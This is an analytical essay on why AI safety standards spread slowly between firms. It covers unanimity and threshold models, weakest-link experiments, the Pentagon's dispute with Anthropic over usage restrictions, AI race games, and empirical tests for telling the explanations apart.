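When the developer cuts its tie to the data supplier, the supplier's zero drops out of the product in the unanimity rule's formula. If the developer can't do without the data, it needs a new supplier, and switching helps only if the new one has adopted the standard or soon will.

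Being able to drop a holdout has the same effect on the spread of adoption as having a lower threshold. Suppose each firm waits for two others, and a share $q$ of firms can drop one of the two when it is the last obstacle. These firms need only one adopting partner. The function $G$ from the earlier equation becomes

$$G(a)=(1-q)\,a^2+q\,(2a-a^2),$$

and the same argument about the last few holdouts gives a critical seed share of

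$$s_c=1-\frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

as long as $q$ is below one half. Above that, any positive seed share is enough.

| Firms that can drop a holdout | Critical seed share | Final adoption from 30% seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 43% |
| 10% | 44% | 54% |
| 25% | 33% | 86% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

Even a little freedom to switch partners therefore makes a large difference. It also makes the unanimity rule harder to test, because firms that drop holdouts and firms that never needed unanimity look the same in a count of adopters. Researchers can tell them apart by checking contracts to see whether a firm dropped the holdout before adopting or kept dealing with it.

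A developer can stop buying from a data supplier, but it can't avoid competing with a careless rival by refusing to deal with it. Being able to choose partners therefore weakens the hypothesis about trading partners but barely affects the one about rivals.

### When the industry splits

The same five firms could also end up in two separate groups. Suppose the developer drops the data supplier and adopts, but the software firm, which doesn't want to report incidents, leaves the developer and trains its own small model on the supplier's data. The cloud company and the developer have then adopted, while the data supplier, the software firm and the hospital have not. The hospital had nothing against the rules, but the only firm it waits for will never adopt.

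After a split, each firm deals only with firms that made the same choice, so none has a partner to wait for or persuade. When two willing firms are each waiting for the other, persuading one of them can end the block. A split is harder to undo because the adopters no longer do business with the holdouts and so have lost most of their influence over them.

*Threshold cascade dynamics on coevolving networks* (Min and San Miguel, 2023) simulates a network whose ties change while a practice spreads. A node adopts the practice once more than a given share of its neighbours have. In each time step, every tie between an adopter and a non-adopter breaks with probability $p$, and the non-adopter replaces it with a tie to another non-adopter chosen at random. It is therefore the non-adopters that switch partners, as the software firm did.

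The main example had 100,000 nodes with an average of three ties each, 20 initial adopters and a threshold of 18%, so a node with up to five ties would adopt once one neighbour had. Adoption spread through most of the network when $p$ was low, but when $p$ was high, the first adopters ended up in small, isolated groups and nearly all the other nodes stayed in one large cluster of non-adopters.

However, moderate switching helped adoption spread. Cascades can't reach nodes that start out disconnected from the rest of the network, but a few of these nodes gained a connection when a non-adopter picked them as a new partner. At a $p$ of about 0.4, almost every node belonged to a single cluster of adopters.

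This benefit depends on the low threshold. Under unanimity, a firm that swaps an adopting partner for a non-adopting one always makes its own adoption harder, because the new partner blocks it, while the reverse swap always helps. Who switches therefore matters at least as much as how often they switch. *Coeovolutionary Threshold Dynamics* (2009), an earlier model with one-way ties, allows both kinds of swap. A node that disagrees with one of its four neighbours breaks that tie and forms a new one at random.

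### What happens in the laboratory

Economists have studied a similar problem with real people, using what they call weakest-link games. Each player chooses an effort level, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. The standard version comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Efforts run from 1 to 7, and in points, each player earns

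$$60+20\times(\text{lowest effort in the group})-10\times(\text{own effort}).$$

Each player earns 130 points if everyone chooses 7 and 70 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only 10. A player who knew the others' choices would earn the most by matching the lowest one, much like a firm that raises its safety standards only to the level of its weakest partner's.

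Pairs of players often managed to settle on high effort, but groups of 14 to 16 quickly sank towards the lowest. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, noted that uncertainty about what other players would do seemed to drive the results. Suppose the other players all choose either 7, the highest effort, or 1, the lowest. Choosing 7 earns more on average than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. If each does so with a probability of 95%, that chance is 95% in a pair but only 46% in a group of 16. Players in a large group can therefore sensibly choose low effort even when nearly everyone wants to cooperate.

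In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let players choose whom to interact with. Their 2011 working paper describes groups of 8 and 24 who played 30 rounds with the same payoffs. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the others, two players interacted only if both wanted to, and each player's reward depended on the lowest effort among the people they interacted with. Players who interacted with fewer people earned proportionally less.

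The results for groups of eight were very different:

| | Fixed partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 8 | 10 |
| Average effort in the first round | 5.66 | 5.99 |
| Average effort over all rounds | 4.00 | 6.85 |
| Average of the lowest effort in each group | 2.93 | 6.27 |

Four of the eight groups with fixed partners sank towards an effort of 1, although three reached 7 for part of the game. When players could choose their partners, everyone in nine of the ten groups was choosing 7 within ten rounds. Groups of 24 never coordinated on high effort with fixed partners, but did so quickly when players could choose.

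Players improved their groups by excluding people who made little effort. A partner excluded a player in the next round 38.5% of the time if the player had made less effort than the partner and the least effort of anyone the partner interacted with. The figure was 0.6% for players who had made at least as much effort as their partner. More than 70% of the excluded low-effort players then raised their effort.

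Exclusion was also mostly temporary. After round 10, everyone interacted with everyone else in all but one of the groups of eight. In theory, a group could have split permanently, because isolated subgroups that each settled on a different effort could all have been stable. This didn't happen because the excluded players usually wanted to come back and the others let them.

Players were willing to exclude others because doing so could raise their earnings. Suppose six of a player's seven partners choose 7 and the last chooses 1. If the player also chooses 7 and keeps all seven partners, they earn 10 points. Dropping the partner who chose 1 raises that to 111, or six sevenths of 130. But about half the time, exclusion reduced the excluder's earnings in that round.

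Riedl and colleagues also found that choosing partners helped even when excluded players lost nothing. This suggests that partner choice works partly by protecting careful players from careless ones, as well as by punishing the careless. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* found a similar benefit in a simpler game, in which players choose between a safe option and a better one that needs cooperation.

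People don't always choose their ties well, though. *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (2024) studied a game in which players benefit more from their own effort when their partners also work hard. Players who chose their own ties formed too few and missed some of the gains from working together.

### How far the experiments apply to firms

The experiments suggest that a credible threat to leave can raise standards without anyone having to leave for good. This should apply best where one careless firm spoils the result for its partners, as with incident reports or content labels. The experiments also give reason to doubt that many firms would wait years for a holdout if they had a good alternative.

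The players could look up everyone's effort in every earlier round, whereas AI companies have weakened published commitments without announcing it. Players could also drop a partner with a click and restore the tie in the next round. A company that changes its AI supplier may have to rebuild and retest its systems, so it's unlikely to switch twice in quick succession.

Every player was also replaceable. In a group of eight, a player who excluded someone lost at most one seventh of their possible ties. But a developer whose only supplier of suitable chips refuses to adopt a standard can't drop that supplier without giving up most of its business.

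But the most important difference is probably that all the players earned most when everyone chose the highest effort, so they had no reason to want a partner who did less. AI companies and their customers may disagree about how strict a safety requirement should be. If they do, the freedom to leave gives power to whichever side can more easily find another partner.

### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

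A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) shows how a buyer can use that power against a supplier's restrictions. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

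That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He told its representatives that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised these concerns. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

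The government argued that the restrictions were themselves dangerous. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic replied that it had no way to shut down or alter a model once the military was using it.

Two courts have reached different conclusions, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but noted that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier.

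On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems.

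On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

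### How easily can AI buyers switch?

Some federal agencies stopped using Claude almost immediately. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Classified military systems took much longer. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days from early March, and Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research, expected to finish by the end of that month.

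Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in describing the switch as a success.

The government didn't find Anthropic entirely replaceable. In April, while the military was removing Claude, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for finding software vulnerabilities. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos. A buyer may find the most capable model much harder to replace than an ordinary one.

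If a buyer can replace a supplier in six or seven months, a holdout can delay the buyer by about that long, so waiting for a replaceable trading partner is a poor explanation for a delay of several years. The Pentagon has more money and stricter security rules than most buyers. A small software firm could probably change models faster, although it would have to retest its product. A hospital that buys the finished product may have no say in which model the product uses.

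Using several models at once makes adoption easier or harder depending on what the buyer needs. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 70% chance of meeting a safety requirement, independently of the others. If the buyer can send all its sensitive work to one compliant supplier, it needs only one of the three to comply, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. If the buyer needs complete incident reports from every model it uses, all three must comply, and the chance falls to 34%.

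Developers have far fewer alternatives further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the processors they use to train AI models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which gives some developers an alternative to Nvidia. But Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

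In the earlier industry of twelve firms, developers waited for both cloud companies, so when one refused to adopt, only the other cloud company adopted. If the developers can instead move all their work to the willing cloud company, eleven of the twelve firms adopt. If both cloud companies refuse, the developers have nowhere to move, and nobody adopts. We should therefore expect firms to wait longest for their trading partners where developers depend on chipmakers and cloud companies, and only briefly where buyers can choose between several similar models.

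### Did the Pentagon weaken the standard?

The department's power to leave affected Anthropic, which gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. It kept the last two, even though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The department went to other suppliers instead. The number of companies with such restrictions may not have changed, but the restrictions no longer cover the military's use of AI.

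Hegseth's order to contractors would have gone much further, because it told every company that supplied the military to cut its own ties with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. Safety requirements spread through contracts, and the order would have used the same influence to isolate a company that kept its restrictions, but Judge Lin's ruling blocked it.

The surviving designation could still discourage other developers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's decision, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat itself, according to Bot Mutiny. Some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently share her concern, since they filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

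Researchers could test whether the pressure has spread by comparing the usage restrictions in other developers' military contracts before and after February 2026. If those developers dropped similar restrictions, the department's treatment of Anthropic probably weakened the standard across the industry. If they never had such restrictions, the department only moved its business to companies that already agreed with it.

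## What else could make adoption slow, and how could the explanations be told apart?

Safety standards could spread slowly even if no firm insisted on unanimity. A firm might benefit from cutting corners whatever its rivals do. The standards might be unfinished or too expensive, or firms might be waiting to learn what the law will require. Or each firm might need only some of its partners to adopt, but there might be too few easily persuaded firms to start the spread. The best way to distinguish these explanations from unanimity is to see what a firm does when the last holdout among its partners adopts. Publication dates alone can't distinguish them, because most AI developers published around events that affected all of them at once.

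### When cutting corners pays regardless

A developer might skip safety work because skipping it earns more whether or not its rivals are careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models an AI race in which this can happen. Two developers compete over multiple rounds for a large prize. Safe development costs money and takes longer, but customers who find out that a developer was unsafe will refuse its product, and a disaster may wipe out everything an unsafe developer has earned.

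The table gives a developer's average payoff per round for one set of values in the paper. The prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at safe speed, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. Customers have a 50% chance of finding out in any round, and the risk of disaster is also 50%.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 2 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76 | 38 |

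Each developer earns more by developing unsafely, whether or not the other is safe. Yet both would earn more if both were safe than if neither were. A developer in this position would still do better by cutting corners even if all its rivals became safe, so it isn't waiting for them to change.

A rival's behaviour starts to matter when the risk is higher. Let $s$ be the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, and $p$ the risk of disaster. Two safe developers share the prize, while an unsafe one beats a safe rival to all of it. Leaving out the small income that developers earn along the way, cutting corners against a safe rival pays when $(1-p)s>\tfrac12$, or

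$$p<1-\frac{1}{2s}.$$

With $s=1.5$, the limit is about 67%. Above it, a developer does best by matching its rivals, and the full payoffs imply a threshold for each level of risk. (The paper doesn't calculate these thresholds.)

| Risk of disaster | Share of rivals that must be safe before safety pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | No share is enough |
| 68% | 90% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 75% | 57% |

There is therefore only a narrow range of risks in which a developer would wait for nearly all its rivals to be safe before becoming safe itself. But this result depends on treating each pair of developers as running a separate race. In a single race for one prize, one faster rival can take everything, so a developer would have good reason to insist that every rival be safe. Which version is closer to AI development depends on whether a company that falls a few months behind loses some of its sales or nearly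 all of them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, since laboratories can also cooperate, for example on shared safety benchmarks.

People act as if more than their own payoffs mattered. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar race in pairs. In every round, Unsafe paid more than Safe whatever the opponent chose, and it moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

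Players often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This is some evidence for the first premise of the unanimity hypothesis, that what one firm does depends on what others do. But it isn't evidence about unanimity itself, because when a player has only one opponent, "all my rivals" and "any of my rivals" mean the same thing.

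The finding is also exploratory. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk or a player's general attitude to risk affected the choices, and found no significant effect of either. They warn that the link between one player's move and the other's next move may not be causal, since both depend on what happened earlier in the game.

Payoffs alone predict behaviour poorly in this game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that an evolutionary model, at its main setting, predicts 99.2% Unsafe choices at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. Human players showed no such drop between medium and high risk. A Qwen language model never chose Unsafe when the instructions described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when they described a different scenario with the same payoffs.

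### Copying successful rivals

The developers that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate don't wait for one another. Each is either always safe or always unsafe, and adds up its payoffs from races against all its neighbours. From time to time, a developer A looks at a random neighbour B and copies B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{f_A-f_B}},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are their total payoffs. Because these totals usually differ by a lot, A nearly always copies a neighbour that has earned more and hardly ever copies one that has earned less.

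When all developers race each other, copying makes the outcome worse for the group. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, summarises earlier work on 100 developers. Safety is better for the group once the risk exceeds $1-1/s$, but unsafe development still wins until the risk reaches $1-1/(3s)$. With $s=1.5$, unsafe development wins at any risk between 33% and 78%, even though safety would be better for the group.

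Cimpeanu and colleagues tested whether this depends on which developers compete with each other. They compared a group in which everyone competes with everyone, a square grid in which each developer competes with four neighbours, and two kinds of network with hubs. The grid made almost no difference. Both hub networks reduced unsafe behaviour in short races across most combinations of speed and risk, and the one in which a developer's rivals more often compete with each other reduced it further.

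A likely reason is that a hub collects payoffs from many races, so it looks successful and its neighbours copy it. In the example above, a safe hub then earns 51 from each tie, while an unsafe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns only 38. When the researchers divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the benefit of hubs disappeared. The result therefore holds only if companies imitate rivals with large total profits, even when those profits are spread thinly across markets.

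Hubs, the firms with the most ties, can have far more influence under imitation than under unanimity. In very long races with imitation, making the best-connected of 1,000 developers permanently safe was usually enough to make all the others safe. Under unanimity, unequal numbers of ties help most firms adopt but don't by themselves lower the critical seed share, and a hub's adoption leads only those firms whose other partners have all adopted to follow. If a prominent AI company's adoption regularly led firms to adopt while their other partners were still holding out, imitation would be the better explanation.

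These simulations can't show how fast safety standards should spread among real companies, because the simulated developers can't respond directly to a rival's choice, adopt part of a standard or expect a law. But the simulations give a reason to doubt that adoption is slow because a few companies dominate.

### Costs, unfinished standards and future laws

Some standards may be spreading slowly because they aren't ready or cost too much. A rival's adoption doesn't make the highest level of security for model weights achievable or make tests for dangerous capabilities less ambiguous. Cost is a weaker explanation for the slow adoption of cheap measures, such as appointing a risk officer.

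Falling costs can produce a wave of adoption that looks like firms copying one another. Suppose a standard gets steadily cheaper as auditors gain experience and templates appear, and the most each firm would pay for it varies across firms along a bell curve. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) point out in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that adoption then follows an S-shaped curve even if no firm influences another.

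Firms may also wait for a law because they don't want to do the work twice. Suppose a voluntary standard costs $10 million to adopt and brings in $3 million a year in extra business. A law will arrive in two years and may require a different standard, which would cost another $10 million. Waiting gives up $6 million in business, so it makes sense if the chance of a different standard is above 60%. With one year to go, a chance above 30% is enough. The incentive to wait grows as the law approaches, until the final text appears and firms know which standard it requires.

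This could help explain why no new developer published a framework for most of 2025, while Europe and California were settling their rules. It can't explain why twelve companies had published before any law required them to. It also doesn't fit developers the laws don't cover, unless they expect to be covered later.

### A few firms that are easy to persuade

Firms may base their decision on how many others have adopted, but differ in the number they need to see (their threshold). A few firms with low thresholds can then determine whether the rest adopt. This would fit a quick start followed by a standstill, since the willing firms would adopt early but their number would fall just short of what the others need.

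Almirall and colleagues simulated 1,000 firms to measure how much such a minority can matter. They gave a small share of firms, which they call misfits, low thresholds and raised everyone else's to keep the average at 70%. A firm adopts once the share of its better-performing neighbours that have adopted reaches its threshold. They call the result a cascade if at least half of all firms adopt, adoption takes no more than 45 periods to go from 10% to 50%, and adoption rises by at least two percentage points in at least one period.

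In the main experiment, making 5% of firms misfits raised the chance of a cascade from 20% to 86%. An earlier run, which the researchers used to choose their settings, showed a rise from about 30% to 80%. Other runs with 5% misfits on the same kind of network produced cascades only 49% to 58% of the time. Misfits clearly made cascades more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the researchers deliberately chose settings close to the tipping point.

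Misfits also weren't always the best use of a given amount of persuasion. The researchers compared them with a small reduction for everyone, holding the total change in thresholds constant. At the smaller of two totals, misfits did slightly better, producing a cascade 40% of the time against 37%. At the larger total, lowering everyone's threshold produced a cascade every time, compared with 74% for misfits.

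The bigger problem for AI safety is that adopting a standard may bring little reward. Digital firms in the model grow about ten times as fast as traditional ones, which is why others want to copy them. When they grew only one and a half to two times as fast, cascades almost never happened. A safety standard is unlikely to double a developer's growth and may slow it down. So a few enthusiasts may be much less effective at spreading safety standards than at spreading profitable technology.

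### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict for individual firms, even when they produce the same total number of adopters.

| Explanation | Effect of extra partners | What triggers a firm's adoption | Effect of one permanent holdout | Firms that a new law doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Delay | The last partner adopts | Blocks every firm that waits for it | Adopt if the law moves their last holdout |
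| Mixed thresholds | Little on average if the threshold is a share; faster if it is a number | Enough partners adopt | Blocks only firms that can't reach their threshold without it | Adopt if the law moves enough of their partners |
| Ordinary contagion | Faster | Contact with any adopter, with some probability | Hardly any | Become more likely to adopt as their partners do |
| Unsafe development pays | None | The firm's own costs or rewards change | None | Don't adopt |
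| Unfinished or costly standard | None | A finished text or cheaper tools | None | Adopt if the law makes the standard clearer or cheaper |
| Waiting for law | None | A final text or deadline | None | Don't adopt |

In ordinary contagion, each adopting partner gives a firm another chance to pick up a practice. If that chance is 10% per quarter for each partner, a firm with five adopting partners has a 41% chance of adopting in a quarter. Under unanimity, extra partners make adoption less likely, because each one is another possible holdout.

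The order in which firms adopt should therefore give some evidence about the rule they follow. Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, simulated several kinds of spread on records of real contacts, such as those in a workplace. People with more ties always tended to adopt earlier under ordinary contagion, but they sometimes adopted later under threshold rules. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020) similarly notes that the most central individuals may adopt late when a behaviour needs more than simple contact to spread.

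On the workplace network, this difference separated threshold rules from the other kinds of spread with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the thresholds there were between 1% and 10% of a person's contacts, far below unanimity. The method also worked less well with data on only the first adopters, which is all that anyone studying a half-finished spread among AI companies would have.

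The last column of the table may offer the cleanest test. Suppose a law forces a large developer to adopt a standard but does not bind some of its partners abroad. If those partners were waiting only for the law, they still have no reason to adopt, but if the developer was their last holdout, they should adopt soon afterwards. To rule out the softer rules, the test also needs foreign partners that still have another holdout, and these should not adopt.

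### Why timing can mislead

A study of doctors shows how easily researchers can mistake a common cause for influence. In the 1950s, sociologists recorded when doctors in four Illinois cities began prescribing a new antibiotic, tetracycline. Their book, *Medical Innovation*, became a standard example of a product spreading from colleague to colleague.

Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the records of 121 doctors, 105 of whom had adopted the drug within 17 months. At first, doctors' contacts seemed to have a strong influence. Doctors whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting as doctors with no adopting contacts. But the drug's first manufacturer had planned 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the first year, and its advertising had built up at about the same time as the number of adopters. When the researchers added advertising to the analysis,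 the effect of contacts was no longer statistically significant under any of four ways of measuring it.

International summits could play the part of the advertising for AI developers, because they reached many companies at once and gave them a deadline. An analysis that left out the Paris summit of February 2025 would probably show developers strongly influencing one another, only because so many published in the same few weeks.

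Similar firms may also act alike without influencing each other. Suppose three companies have leaders who worry about catastrophic risks. That worry may lead the companies to watch one another closely and also lead each to publish a safety policy early. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that data on ties and behaviour generally can't separate similarity from influence without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that network data rarely include enough about the people in them to rule out similarity as the explanation.

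Shalizi and Thomas found that the reverse mistake is also possible, because simple imitation can make behaviour look as if it depends on a lasting trait when it doesn't. Nine of the twelve developers with frameworks are American. American law or culture might make companies more willing to publish, but the same pattern could arise if the first few to publish happened to be American and American companies mostly watch each other.

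Companies can also influence each other, or respond to plans before they are carried out. If OpenAI tells Google that it will publish a policy in March, and Google responds by publishing one in February, the dates wrongly suggest that Google influenced OpenAI. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that their method misses joint decisions and responses to what others are expected to do. Both seem likely among AI companies, which often sign pledges together and talk publicly about each other's plans.

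Even adoption in the right order doesn't prove that a firm was waiting for everyone. In a version of Almirall and colleagues' model in which each firm had 20 neighbours, firms typically adopted when nearly all their better-performing neighbours already had. A firm with a lower threshold could easily adopt under the same apparent unanimity, because adopters in the model grow so quickly that they soon make up most of the better-performing firms.

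### What about twenty developers can show

Disproving the unanimity rule for a particular firm doesn't require statistics, so the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge are enough. A firm that adopts before a partner named in advance is a clear counterexample.

Any order of adoption fits the rule unless each company's list of the others it is waiting for is made in advance. The second company to publish could have been waiting for the first or for nobody. The twelfth could have been waiting for any combination of the eleven before it, or none, which gives 2,048 possible lists.

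Even a small sample could provide some support if each firm's partners were listed in advance. If firms adopted in random order, a firm with three listed partners would adopt after all of them one time in four. Twenty developers could form at most five separate groups, each with one such firm and its three partners. The chance of the predicted firm coming last in all five groups would then be 1 in 1,024. Real companies don't adopt in random order, though, and they share many of the same rivals, so the actual evidence would be much weaker.

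The clustering of dates weakens the evidence further. Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared in early 2025, so two companies picked at random from the twelve have about a one in three chance of both having published in that quarter, whether or not either was watching the other. If the seven count as a single response to the summit, the twelve publications are only six separate events.

The shape of the adoption curve gives a rough check that doesn't require a list of partners. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) works out what several explanations imply for a large population, however much its members differ. If people simply take a while to act, new adoptions become steadily rarer. If adoption spreads by contagion, the rate of adoption divided by $p(1-p)$ must always fall, where $p$ is now the share that has adopted. Adoption through thresholds can speed up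 much more sharply. If people learn from adopters' results, adoption slows before it speeds up.

Among the twenty signatories, the adoption rate divided by $p(1-p)$ was about five times as high in early 2025 as in the previous seven months. Taken at face value, this rules out both simple delay and pure contagion. It is consistent with adoption thresholds, but a deadline would explain it at least as well. Young also warns that this kind of test can't establish the cause and can't replace data on individuals.

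Curve shapes are more useful when there are many adopters. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) applied a similar test to monthly data on home solar panels. The measure that should have stayed stable under a threshold rule kept changing sign, which suggested thresholds weren't the main influence. With twelve AI developers, moving one or two publication dates by a month could change the result. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, found that typical adoption curves fit both learning from others and differences between adopters, and concluded that other information is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

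### The data a decisive test would need

A decisive test would compare what firms do when one of their partners adopts for reasons unrelated to them, such as a new owner or a new local law. For some firms that depend on this partner, it will have been the last holdout, while others will still be waiting for at least one more partner. If firms need unanimity, the first group should adopt promptly and the second should not adopt. Under ordinary contagion, both groups should become more likely to adopt. If the obstacle is cost or the profits from unsafe practices, neither group should change much.

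Such a test needs more firms than there are frontier developers. Suppose 60% of the firms with no other holdout adopt within six months, compared with 20% of the rest. Researchers would need about 22 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing suppliers and buyers is more realistic because there are thousands of them, but the results might not apply to competing developers, who have different reasons to wait.

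For each firm, researchers would need to know:

- which firms it was waiting for, and how many of them had to adopt, according to contracts or internal documents written before it adopted
- when it began work on the standard, when the work was ready and when it announced the result
- what adopting would cost, and whether the firm was technically able to do it
- which laws applied to it, and which it expected to apply later
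- what it knew privately about its partners' plans
- when incidents, summits or large customers put pressure on it

The delay between finishing a safety policy and announcing it would be especially informative. A company that finished its policy in March but published it in September, a week after its last rival, was probably waiting for the others, whereas one that finished in September was probably just slow. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) tries to use the adoption times of a person and their contacts to identify why that person adopted, including the possibility that nobody influenced them. Its tests use simulated data with exact adoption times, but a company's publication date may be months later than its decision.

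An industry body could also measure thresholds directly by asking each developer to sign a sealed, binding pledge to adopt a standard once enough rivals have pledged to do so. Each developer would name the rivals and choose how many of them must pledge. A developer that required every rival on its list would have a threshold of unanimity, and one that refused at any number would have some other reason for holding back. Developers might still ask for more than they need to put pressure on rivals, but a binding pledge is harder to make lightly than a public statement. Han reports simulations in which voluntary agreements worked well when they penalised only companies that signed and then broke their word, so such a pledge might speed up adoption as well as help show what is delaying it.
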